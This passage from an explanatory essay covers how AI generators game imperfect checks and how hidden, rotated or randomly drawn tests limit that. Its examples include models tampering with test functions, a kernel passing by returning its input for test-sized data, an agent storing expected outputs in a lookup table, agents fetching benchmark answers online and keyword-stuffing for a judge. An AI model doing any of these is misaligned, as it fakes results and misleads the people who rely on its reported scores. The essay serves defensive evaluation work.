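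How quickly cheating spreads depends heavily on what the generator has already learned. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on number puzzles where they could also tamper with the tests or the puzzle. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat during training. The researchers then trained the models that hadn't on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. After further training, one of these models cheated in 96% of its answers, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did. A company that trains a generator on its own past designs should first remove known false passes, since even a few can teach it to cheat.

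Other attempts to provoke cheating have been less successful. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models learned to exploit faulty checks about five times more slowly than they learned to earn reward. Some of the apparent cheating turned out to be genuine attempts at the task, with bugs that weak tests missed.

The form of a check's errors can matter more than their number. Random errors mostly slow training down. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains, they multiply the learning signal by one minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate, so two rates of 5% leave 90% of it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted systematic errors in a check for sums with decimals:

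| Planted error | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Random false accepts or false rejects | Slower, with a similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Nearly all wrong answers pass by about step 50, and learning stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Learning stalls below the usual accuracy |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

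The last two differ because "Certainly" can precede a proper calculation, whereas "python" led the model to write code it couldn't run and then make up a number. When the researchers halved the range of near-misses the check accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer, the check made fewer errors at first but the final result was worse. A low false-accept rate before training is therefore weak evidence that training will be safe.

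### How many candidates

For selection without training, there is an exact answer if the candidates are independent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a supervisor who picks at random among the candidates that pass. If each candidate has probability *a* of being sound and passing, and probability *s* of passing at all, the chance of ending up with a sound one is

(*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*].

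The bracket is the chance that anything passes, and *a*/*s* is a ceiling that no number of candidates can lift. Suppose 1% of layouts are sound and the check accepts all of these:

| Candidates | Perfect check | Accepts 0.1% of unsound layouts | Accepts 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 91% | 17% |

With the weakest check, every candidate after the first hundred is wasted. Iyengar shows that the loss compared with a check that makes no false accepts is at most the number of candidates drawn times the false-accept rate. To guarantee a loss under ten points, the company could draw 100 candidates with the middle check but only two with the weakest.

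Repeating a check is a poor substitute for using a better one. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight AI judges, so a majority vote accepted them. Majority voting lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts.

Iyengar recommends setting the search budget from a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 candidates per task, where the true result is known for each candidate. Plans made this way came within 0.8 points of the best possible choice on new tasks, while every fixed rule he tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. A pilot of that size is practical for short programs but not for buildings, although the company could approximate one with the fire engineers' old studies.

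The company should also count every verdict the generator receives, including those on discarded revisions. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 critics for robots, found that the fewer resources a critic's verdicts take and the more frequent they are, the less information a high score gives about the task. The critics that a generator can query most often are thus usually the least reliable under frequent querying.

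### When to stop

A pass that comes after many failures deserves less trust than an early one. Suppose half of the company's sites are easy, with 20% of layouts sound, and half are hard, with 0.1% sound. The check accepts every sound layout and 1% of unsound ones, and the company draws layouts until one passes. If the first layout passes, it has a 92% chance of being sound. If the twentieth is the first to pass, the chance is only 28%, because 19 failures mean the site is probably hard.

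This gives a stopping rule. If a sound building is worth 1 and an unsound one costs *c*, accepting a design that passes is worthwhile only if its probability of being sound is above *c*/(1 + *c*). For *c* = 4, the threshold is 80%, and the company should give up after seven attempts even if attempts are free. If *c* is above about 11, the company shouldn't accept even a first-time pass.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same effect in real programs. With a cost of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, and for some higher costs it was zero. For other models, the false share rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, for reasons they couldn't identify. The company therefore has to work out the limit from its own generator and check.

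The rule applies to independent attempts. If the generator revises one layout after each verdict, a late pass may mean that the layout really improved or that the generator found a weak spot in the check, and the number of attempts alone doesn't show which. Setting a cap on revisions in advance at least prevents the company from continuing until something passes.

### The best scorer or a random pass

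A pass chosen at random has the average reliability of all passes, but the best-scoring pass comes from the extreme end of the scores, where reliability may be higher or lower. The warehouse cost estimates show both cases. The second column below assumes, as before, that the estimator omits a 6-million roof from one design in a thousand.

| Choice among 1,000 designs | True cost with ordinary errors only (millions) | With occasional missing roofs |
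|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| Random pick from the ten lowest | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Random pick from all | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In the missing-roof case, the design with the lowest estimate has no roof 56% of the time. Picking at random from the ten lowest reduces that to about 10%, which is worth the extra 0.4 million. Picking at random from all the designs that pass ignores the estimates, and makes sense only if nobody trusts the score to rank good designs. If the company can afford contractors' bids for the shortlist, it should get them instead of choosing at random.

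### How far from known designs

A limit on distance keeps the search among designs where people have checked the critics, but it excludes some of the best designs. In training, the limit is often a penalty on *K*. The probability of false passes can change by at most √(*K*/2), so a *K* of 0.02 allows a change of no more than ten percentage points, but the limit doesn't control whether the probability rises or falls. If the original generator already produces many false passes, staying close to it preserves them, and Moya and colleagues show that no such penalty avoids their third limit.

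The evidence on penalties is mixed. In the 2022 experiments, a penalty raised the critic's score at a given distance but did not measurably raise the true score, so it made results look better than they were. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) had more success by training a model to resemble human demonstrations as well as to pass. On the number puzzles that allow tampering, this nearly matched training on the true reward and led to very little cheating, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. The method depends on most of the demonstrations being good.

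For best-of-*N* selection, the bound √(*K*/2) is uninformative for 20 or more candidates, but a simpler bound holds, because selecting from *N* candidates makes any kind of design at most *N* times as likely. If the generator produces a flaw once in 100,000 layouts, the flaw has at most a 1% chance of appearing in the one selected from 1,000. Training has no such guarantee, which is a good reason to prefer selection when the critics are weak.

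The company can also set limits in terms it understands, such as at most two storeys and only door types that appear in past projects. These limits are easy to enforce and don't depend on any critic, but they don't prevent flaws that fall within them, such as the roller door.

### Warning signs

A sudden jump in the scores is worth investigating, since a generator that finds a loophole can improve much faster than one that is learning the task. Such a jump exposed the kernel that scored 283 times faster than its baseline. But a real discovery can also cause a jump, and the kernel with a false 1.74-fold speed-up raised no alarm for two days.

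Scores that reach their maximum and stay there are another sign. The verdicts then no longer distinguish between designs, so the generator can learn little from further training. But successful training can produce the same pattern. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, ordinary training ended with 99.4% of answers passing but only 2.2% correct. A second version, which also used the true labels of some answers, ended with 97.2% correct, so at least that many must have passed.

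A supervisor can also look for features that passing designs have recently begun to share. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the model that cheated most overrode the test function in practically every answer where it cheated, and anyone who compared a handful of those answers would have noticed. But good designs also tend to resemble one another. If every layout suddenly has its exits on the north wall, the company should pause the search until the fire engineers have examined one of the layouts.

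## Keeping some checks hidden from the generator

A held-out check can give the company an earlier warning than the fire engineers can. The generator does not receive this check's contents or results while it searches. Suppose the visible evacuation check runs 50 scenarios, and the company keeps another 1,000 hidden. A generator that has only learned to pass the 50 will probably do worse on the 1,000. The meaning of a difference depends on which scenarios are hidden, how far the two sets of results differed before the search, and how often anyone has used the hidden set.

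### Hidden tests that combine visible features

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench around this comparison. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, whose reference solution has about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests try joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test might do all three in one query. The specification states that people will use the features together, and the reference solution passes every test. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that the hidden tests add no new requirement. They measure the gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

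Nearly all agents came close to a full visible score, while their hidden scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by 27 to 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. The trend is loose, however, as code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

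One agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search dropped the real compiler because the table had a better visible score, but choosing by hidden score would have kept it.

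As searches ran longer, the typical gap stayed above zero and the largest gaps often grew. Changing the search method didn't reliably help either. A method that branches out from the best candidate so far gave one agent, Codex, its highest hidden score but gave another, OpenCode, its largest gap.

### Gaming or incompetence

Zhao and colleagues interpret a positive gap as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. They also found that weaker models have larger gaps, but incompetence would explain that just as well. Suppose two agents don't game the tests, and each visible test needs one feature while each hidden test needs five. An agent that gets each feature right 95% of the time passes 95% of the visible tests but only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the hidden ones, a gap of 18 points. A better agent that gets each feature right 99% of the time has a gap of 4 points. If tests of larger programs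 involve more features, the gap also grows with code size.

The researchers' inspection of the programs supports this explanation for most of the gap. Deliberate exploits such as the table were rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately, and the features couldn't share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate.

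They also tried showing the agents tests that combine features. If agents fail hidden tests only because the visible tests don't require combining features, this should close the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler and barely changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents couldn't build what the tests required. The database result is weaker than it looks, because that task has only 11 hidden tests and the improvement amounts to about three of them.

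The compiler task also casts doubt on the claim that the hidden tests add no new requirement. Of its 299 hidden tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, whereas the visible tests cover ordinary language features. Zhao and colleagues ran these tests on the compiler that Carlini's agents had written. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, and nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs. Another 150 of the hidden tests came from a public test suite that the agents had used during development, so those tests were not hidden from the agents. Without those 150, the compiler would have passed about 66% of the hidden tests.

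A supervisor deciding whether to use a design does not need to know why it did better on the visible checks than on the hidden ones. A database that fails on combined queries is faulty whether the generator gamed the checks or was incompetent. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because better visible checks or a shorter search may help against gaming, but an incompetent generator needs replacing.

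### Why hidden tests work better in some studies

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found hidden tests much less useful. They gave three coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agents could read and edit the remaining tests, so cheating was easy.

Across all three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test:

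| What the solution did | Number |
|---|---|
| Cheated, for example by storing the expected answers | 7 |
| Used a rule of thumb that works only for some inputs | 3 |
| Solved the problem correctly but too slowly | 3 |
| Missed an unusual case | 1 |

Five of the seven cheats were on the nine problems where an honest solution had little chance of passing, because the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions.

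The hidden tests also passed three bad solutions by Claude Code that relied on rules of thumb. A typical rule was to compute the answer for small inputs and print 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually right. A language model that read each solution made only one error on the 145 problems with sound tests, but that result is based on 12 confirmed cheats across all the problems. People reviewed the solutions that any method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so the figures may leave out a cheat that every method missed.

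Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had more success with hidden tests in *KernelBench-Verified*. They worked with KernelBench, the benchmark for AI-written kernels whose tolerance let all-zero outputs pass. Its visible tests mostly use random inputs between 0 and 1, and the models can read the code that generates them. The hidden tests multiply the same inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models wrote a kernel that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

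The clearest exploit was in ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the exact dimensions of the test. This is correct for positive numbers, and the kernel was scored as 374 times faster than the baseline. It failed on the inputs multiplied by −1. Other failures were unintentional, such as a formula for variance that loses accuracy when the numbers are very large or very small.

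Zhang and colleagues then had two language models read the 453 kernels that passed every test and still beat the baseline. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review found that four were real exploits. One model flagged eight more that were mathematically wrong, although their errors stayed within the tolerance. A small number of bad kernels had therefore passed the tests. The hidden tests explain only part of the fall in reported speed. GPT-5.5's average dropped from 1.43 to 0.88 times the baseline's speed, mostly because the researchers switched on a standard acceleration feature in the baseline.

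The studies' results differ mainly because the researchers produced their hidden tests differently. Gabor and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same pool as the visible tests. If 0 is the usual answer to large inputs in that pool, it is also the usual answer to large inputs in a random 30% of it. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the pattern that the exploits relied on, which was that every input was positive.

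One faulty kernel still passed the hidden checks. It was supposed to average a loss over a table of about a billion entries, but it matched the entries with the wrong targets. The hidden inputs were all still random numbers, so the average came out almost the same.

Program size also matters. A contest solution is short enough for a model to read in full, and Gabor and colleagues mention other work in which model judges did considerably worse on repairs to real software. A supervisor whose design is too large to read needs hidden tests more than the contest results suggest.

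For the warehouse, the choice looks like this:

| Hidden scenarios | Example | What they can expose |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same | New random starting positions for the staff | A layout tuned to the 50 visible scenarios |
| Combinations | A power cut, full racks and a blocked aisle at once | Safety features that work only separately |
| A changed regularity | The same scenarios, with a tenth of the staff walking at half speed | A layout that depends on everyone walking briskly |

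All three types run in the same simulator. If the simulator treats a locked door as open, 1,000 hidden scenarios will have the same error as 50 visible ones. At least one hidden check should therefore use a different method, such as a second simulator from another supplier.

The company can't hide everything, because the generator needs a description of what to build. In their tests, Zhang and colleagues changed only the values of the inputs and kept the dimensions fixed, because fast kernels legitimately depend on the dimensions. The company can likewise give the generator the number of people who work in the building without revealing where they stand when the alarm sounds.

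### Keeping the hidden checks out of reach

A check isn't hidden if the generator can look it up. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of real software repairs. The agent wasn't supposed to have the correct repairs, but the bugs came from public projects whose developers had already fixed them, and the agent had access to the web and the projects' version history. A second model that read the transcripts judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In one case, an agent found a web page with the benchmark's hidden tests and correct repairs.

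Cursor then removed the version history and blocked nearly all internet access:

| Model | Score with access | Score without access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The score of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, changed by less than one point. Part of Opus 4.8's drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points without access, so it could apparently have solved around three-quarters of those tasks itself.

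Before the search starts, the company should make sure the generator can't read the hidden scenarios in a published standard, a shared folder or the records of an old project.

### Measuring the disagreement before the search

A gap between visible and hidden scores can also come from the critics. In drug design research, for example, two teams interpreted the same gap in opposite ways.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, studied generators that design molecules to act on a particular protein. They split a set of tested molecules into two halves and trained three models to predict whether a molecule is active. The first two models learned from the same half, with different random choices, and the third learned from the other half. The generator received scores only from the first model. All three were about equally accurate,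 so an active molecule should have scored well on all three.

During the search, the first model's score rose, while the two hidden models' scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generator was exploiting quirks of the first model. They recommended stopping the search when the hidden models' scores stop rising.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, checked whether the models' scores agreed on molecules that no generator had optimised. They set aside a tenth of the molecules, added close variants, and scored them with models trained on the rest. Among the molecules the first model scored highest, its scores differed from the third model's by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one protein, the first model scored its top molecules between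 0.5 and 0.6, but the third model scored them below 0.2.

A generator that simply found more molecules like these would therefore produce a gap without exploiting anything. Langevin and colleagues calculated the range of hidden scores to expect from this initial disagreement at each stage of the search, and the actual scores never fell below that range. They then set up two tasks on which the models agreed from the start, and the gap nearly disappeared.

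This doesn't prove that the generators weren't exploiting flaws in the scoring models, as Langevin and colleagues acknowledge. The expected ranges came from small datasets, one with only 40 active molecules. In the two new tasks, the researchers started the generators from molecules like those the models were trained on, which may explain part of the improvement. Even when all the models agreed, some of the generated molecules were chemically unrealistic.

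Still, the dispute leads to a useful rule. The company should measure how far its visible and hidden critics disagree before the search starts, and count only the additional disagreement as a warning. If *v* is the winner's visible score, then

unexplained gap = average hidden score of unsearched designs with visible score *v* − winner's hidden score,

for scores where higher is better.

The winner's hidden score has to be compared with the hidden scores of designs that have the same visible score, because averages over all designs can mislead. In the earlier cost example, the lowest of 1,000 estimates was 5.4 million, and the true cost of that design was 7.7 million. A second, equally accurate estimator with independent errors would put the winner at 7.7 million on average, which is 2.3 million above the first estimate. A design that nobody had selected, with a first estimate of 5.4 million,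 would also get a second estimate of about 7.7 million, so the optimizer's curse explains the whole gap. The gap looks suspicious only when compared with the average over all designs, where the two estimators agree.

Suppose the company has two evacuation simulators and hides the second from the generator. Before the search, it runs 50 layouts through both. Layouts that take about 150 seconds in the visible simulator average 162 seconds in the hidden one, with a standard deviation of 8. If the search produces a layout that takes 150 seconds in the visible simulator and 165 in the hidden one, the hidden time is only three seconds above that average, which is well within the normal spread. A hidden time of 185 seconds would be 23 seconds above it, nearly three standard deviations, and the fire engineers should look at the layout.

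Sometimes the search reaches visible scores that no earlier layout had. The company then has to extrapolate from the earlier layouts, and should trust the result less.

The rule also helps with SpecBench. A gap that grows during the search is better evidence that the search is doing harm than the size of the gap, which can't distinguish gaming from incompetence. With Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and clearly increased in later steps.

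### How replies use up a hidden check

Each time the generator receives information about a hidden result, it can adapt its next design to the hidden scenarios. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple way to bound the resulting overfitting by counting the replies the generator could have received.

Suppose the 1,000 hidden scenarios are a random sample of the situations that matter, and a layout's score is the share of them in which everyone gets out in time. For one layout chosen without knowledge of the sample, the probability that its score exceeds the true share by at least ε is no more than

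e^(−2*n*ε²),

where *n* is the number of scenarios. This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics.

Now let the generator submit layouts and receive pass or fail after each one. Its final layout depends on those replies and on random draws that one can imagine fixed in advance. After ten replies there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible histories, and so at most 1,024 possible final layouts. Each of them was determined before anyone drew the scenarios, and the replies only select among them. The chance that any of the possible layouts has a badly overstated score is at most the sum of their individual chances. With *h* possible histories and 95% confidence, the overstatement is therefore at most

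√(ln(20*h*) / (2*n*)).

| What the generator learns about 1,000 hidden scenarios | Possible histories | Possible overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 |
| Pass or fail on up to 100 layouts, stopping at the first pass | 100 | 6 |
| Pass or fail on 10 layouts | 1,024 | 7 |
| Pass or fail on 100 layouts | 2¹⁰⁰ | 19 |
| The exact score of 10 layouts | 1,001¹⁰ | 19 |
| Which scenarios one layout failed | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 59 |

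Stopping at the first pass reveals much less about a hidden check than giving 100 replies that could each be a pass or a fail. Every reply before the last is a fail, so only the timing of the pass can vary, and only 100 designs could be the first to pass. An exact score reveals about as much as ten pass/fail replies, and a single list of failed scenarios can reveal enough to make the check useless as a hidden test.

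The supervisor's own choices also add to the possible overstatement. If the company uses the hidden check to pick the best of 1,000 finished layouts, any of the 1,000 could win, so the possible overstatement is 7 points even though the generator never received a reply. Before quoting the winner's score, the company should test the layout on scenarios that were not used to choose it.

Several generators can share a check fairly safely if they don't share the replies. Ten generators that each receive ten pass/fail replies have 10 × 1,024 possible winners between them, and the possible overstatement is 8 points. If they pool what they learn, they have effectively received 100 replies, and the possible overstatement rises to 19 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes a related worry in programming competitions, where a participant may open several accounts to get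 more feedback.

The formula gives a ceiling, and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a generator that has no information about the task can get part of the way there. Suppose a hidden test consists of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The generator submits 100 sets of random answers, and the test reports only whether each set scored above 50%. If the generator then takes the majority answer to each question from the sets that did, its score rises to about 57%, although it would still get 50% on new questions. If it also reverses the answers in the sets that scored below 50% and includes them in the majority vote, it reaches about 60%.

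All these figures cover only a lucky fit to the sample, and not errors in the simulator itself.

### How quickly this happens in practice

Real participants often do less damage than this attack. Blum and Hardt examined a competition on the website Kaggle in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photographs. The teams made 1,785 valid submissions and saw scores based on 3,600 photographs, while another 8,400 decided the final ranking. Overfitting would have made the visible scores better than the final ones. Among the leading 50 submissions, the visible scores were slightly worse, and the difference was within normal chance variation.

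Blum and Hardt suggest this may be because people ignore small fluctuations in a score, which are mostly luck, if they use it only to see whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their previous best. But the evidence comes from one competition with about nine submissions per team, so it gives little reassurance about an AI agent that can submit hundreds of designs in a night.

Zhao and colleagues include a less encouraging earlier study with SpecBench. Agents spent 100 steps improving programs for ten optimisation problems, using scores from a limited set of cases. In 46.8% of the runs, the visible score improved but the score on the full hidden set did not. That figure probably overstates the problem, because it includes runs with even a tiny lucky gain on the visible cases.

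In the same study, agents tried to speed up 43 kernels. The visible test timed each kernel alone, and the hidden one timed it inside the training of a complete model. After ten steps, the share of tasks with a visible improvement was 26 percentage points higher than the share with a real one. After 100 steps, the difference was 58 points. The hidden test measured something different from the visible one, so the difference isn't purely a result of using up a sample.

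Asking the agents to review their own work for such problems did not reliably fix them. On kernels, two versions of the review cut the rate of false improvements from 78.5% to about 60%, but two others did not help. On the optimisation problems, one version raised the rate from 44% to 65%.

Checks thus appear to lose their usefulness faster with agents than with human competitors, though no study here compares the two on the same task. Until better evidence exists, the company should plan for the upper bound and not count on a milder effect.

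### What to report back and when to retire a check

The generator should receive nothing from the hidden check during the search. The supervisor runs the check on the winning design once the search is over. If the design fails and the company tells the generator to continue, that instruction is a reply from the check and should be counted. Training the generator on designs that the hidden check selected should also be counted as a reply.

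People can reveal hidden checks without meaning to. An engineer who notices that the winning design failed in the blocked-aisle scenarios might add "keep aisles near exits clear" to the instructions. That could improve the building, but it reveals far more to the generator than a single fail would. The company can still make the change, as long as it then treats those scenarios as visible. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that a model told which hidden tests it failed could adjust its output to those tests without fixing the underlying bug.

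In some long searches, the company needs to know along the way whether it is making progress. Blum and Hardt's Ladder method suits this case. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the company reports only when the best hidden score first reaches 85%, 90%, 95% or 100%. Over 100 submissions, about 4.6 million sequences of reports are possible, and the possible overstatement is just under 10 points, half as much as with 100 pass/fail replies. Over 1,000 submissions, it rises only to 12 points.

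A method by Dwork and colleagues compares the visible and hidden scores. If they are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. This usually gives the generator almost no new information, so the hidden check becomes less reliable mainly when the generator overfits.

To decide when to retire a check, the company first sets the largest overstatement it can accept. The formula then gives the number of pass/fail replies it can afford:

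| Hidden scenarios | Replies if 5 points is acceptable | Replies if 10 points is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | None, as the margin is already 7 points | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 24 |
| 5,000 | 31 | 139 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 284 |

These limits are cautious, so a company that exceeds them slightly hasn't necessarily been misled. But they show how small most hidden test sets are for this purpose. SpecBench has about 93 hidden tests per task, so the margin would be 13 points even with no replies and a random sample of tests.

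The company should retire a check immediately, whatever the count, if an access log shows that the generator opened the check's file, if a design contains values that appear only in the hidden scenarios, or if someone publishes the scenarios. It should also stop relying on the check's past results for any design made after the leak.

A retired check can still be used as a visible one, which gives the generator more scenarios to work with. SpecBench suggests that this helps on some tasks but makes results worse on others, so the company should watch the remaining hidden scores after making the check visible. It also needs new hidden scenarios, which are easiest to supply from a large pool prepared in advance.

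## Rotating checks and drawing them at random

A hidden check works only as long as the generator can't learn what is in it. Drawing checks at random protects the company even if the generator has learned all 20 of them, because it can't predict which five will be used and so can't tailor a layout to them.

A generator can learn to tailor its output to a critic that never changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an AI optimiser detected that a judge model gave higher scores to text containing certain keywords, so it opened every explanation with the same preamble full of them. This raised the scores but added nothing to the explanations.

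Four different practices make checks less predictable:

| Practice | In the warehouse | What the generator can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Random test inputs | New starting positions for the staff in every run | Errors in the simulator |
| A random subset of checks | Five of 20 checks, drawn by lot | Faults that few or none of the 20 detect |
| Alternating critics during training | One of three simulators scores each round of layouts | Errors that all three share |
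| Replacing critics over time | A new simulator every year | Errors that the old and new simulators share |

### Random test inputs

Fresh inputs expose designs that rely on stored answers, but not designs that exploit other flaws. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a model to write faster GPU kernels. Of its 250 programs, 82 exploited a gap in how they were timed and would have looked just as fast on any inputs.

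Random inputs can also miss rare faults. If a fault appears for a share *r* of inputs, *n* random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. For example, 50 random runs have about a 60% chance of missing a bottleneck that matters for 1% of starting positions. One of Veit's sample contracts requires 1,024 random inputs per configuration, but the fault it is meant to catch appears mainly when certain intermediate values are large. If random inputs rarely produce large values, running more of them adds little. The company should therefore add some difficult scenarios by hand.

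### Five checks out of 20

Suppose the company can afford only five of its 20 checks per layout and draws them by lot. If *k* of the 20 would detect a fault, it slips through with probability

C(20 − *k*, 5) / C(20, 5),

where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five things from *n*.

| Checks drawn | Fault that one check detects | Fault that four detect | The same fault after up to ten fresh draws |
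|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 28% | 96% |
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 36% |
| 15 | 25% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A fault that no check detects gets through every time.

The last column shows how resubmission defeats a random draw. With five checks, the generator can resubmit the same faulty layout until it gets a draw that leaves out the checks the layout fails. Fixing the draw for each design isn't quite enough, because the generator can move one rack by ten centimetres and submit a new design. The company should fix the draw for the whole site or allow only a few submissions. It can also keep every failed check in all later draws for that site, so that a layout can't get past the check by luck. Under any of these rules, the generator can still learn something from repeated replies, as it can with a hidden check.

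A pool of candidates creates the same problem even without resubmission. Suppose the 20 cheapest layouts all have the fault that four checks detect. If each layout gets its own draw, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%, and the company will probably choose one that does. If the whole pool shares one draw, the chance is 28%. Better still, the company can use the draw to narrow the pool and then run all 20 checks on the layout it selects.

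### Announced and unannounced tests

Economists have studied when an examiner should reveal what a test will cover. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares the problem to catching speeding drivers. Suppose the police can watch 10 kilometres of a 100-kilometre road and fine drivers 100 euros for each kilometre on which they catch them speeding. If nobody knows where the police are, the expected fine for speeding is 10 euros per kilometre. A driver who gains 5 euros per kilometre by speeding will therefore slow down for the whole road, but one who gains 20 euros won't slow down at all. Announcing the location would at least make the second driver slow down for the 10 kilometres being watched.

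Lazear concludes that for students who find learning costly, the school should announce exactly what the test requires. The warehouse company faces a similar choice. Suppose each failed check counts as much as 100,000 euros of extra building cost, and the company draws five of 20 checks at random without announcing them. A generator that minimises the expected total will meet any requirement that costs less than 25,000 euros and ignore the rest. If the company announces the five checks, the generator will spend up to 100,000 euros on each of those requirements and nothing on the other 15. Requirements that are expensive to meet, such as an extra staircase, therefore belong among the checks that the company always runs.

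Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, examine the related method of hiding how much each measure will count. They cite US law schools that responded to a published ranking formula by admitting fewer full-time students, which raised median test scores. The schools also created jobs for their own graduates. In the paper's model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. The employer wants effort on both but can't get it from every type of worker by publishing a simple pay formula. So the employer announces that a coin toss will decide which task pays more.

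A worker who dislikes risk responds by dividing effort more evenly. If only the drawn task pays, and the worker puts some effort into both, the gap between the two efforts is

ln λ / (*r*β),

where λ is how many times as costly the harder task is, *r* is the worker's risk aversion and β is the strength of the reward. Doubling the risk aversion halves the gap.

A worker who is indifferent to risk cares only about average pay, which is the same under the coin toss as under a published formula with equal weights. Such a worker puts all effort into the easier task either way. A generator is usually trained to get the highest average score, so it resembles this worker much more than the cautious one. Randomly changing the weights in a total score may therefore do little to balance its designs.

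Ederer and colleagues consider only pay that is a weighted sum of the two results. They acknowledge that some other published rule could give the worker the same incentives as the coin toss and cost the employer less, though people would find it hard to understand. A program would not have that difficulty, so the company can tell the generator that it will score each layout by its worst result, or that it will reject any layout that fails a check. Either rule penalises neglecting a requirement without any randomness.

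### Inspection games

Inspection games model an inspector who can't check everything and a party that may want to conceal a violation. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses an inspector who gains by announcing a strategy and committing to it. In practice, the inspector can publish the odds of an inspection and keep only the result of the draw secret.

Suppose a violation saves *g* if nobody discovers it and costs *L* if somebody does. With an inspection probability of *p*, and inspections that always discover violations, complying is the better choice when

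*p* > *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If leaving out a fire door saves 50,000 euros and discovery costs 450,000, a 10% inspection rate is enough to make the omission unprofitable. But if the generator can resubmit after a failed check, it loses almost nothing, and as the loss *L* approaches zero, the necessary inspection rate approaches 100%.

This kind of deterrence also requires a generator that responds to the odds. An AI agent that reads the rules can do so, and a trained generator adjusts to the average of past draws. A generator that produces 1,000 layouts without feedback doesn't respond, so the drawn checks can catch some of its faulty layouts but can't make it produce fewer.

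### When a known rule works better

If the company hides the rule that aisles must be three metres wide, it will reject sound layouts with narrower aisles and teach the generator nothing useful. It can mostly avoid this by publishing all 20 requirements and hiding only which ones it will test.

Some requirements also matter more than others. If the company always checks evacuation and floor load, it has three draws left for the other 18 checks. A fault that only one of those 18 can detect then goes undetected 83% of the time instead of 75%. That small increase is worth accepting because the company never misses a fault that the evacuation or floor-load check can detect.

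Noisy checks are another reason for caution, because their false rejections then depend partly on which checks are drawn. Suppose two of the 20 checks always wrongly reject one particular sound layout. That layout passes 55% of draws, and the generator can't easily determine whether the layout, the check or the draw caused a failure. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, analyse inspections that can raise false alarms and assume that the inspector tells the other party the procedure in advance.

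### Car emissions tests

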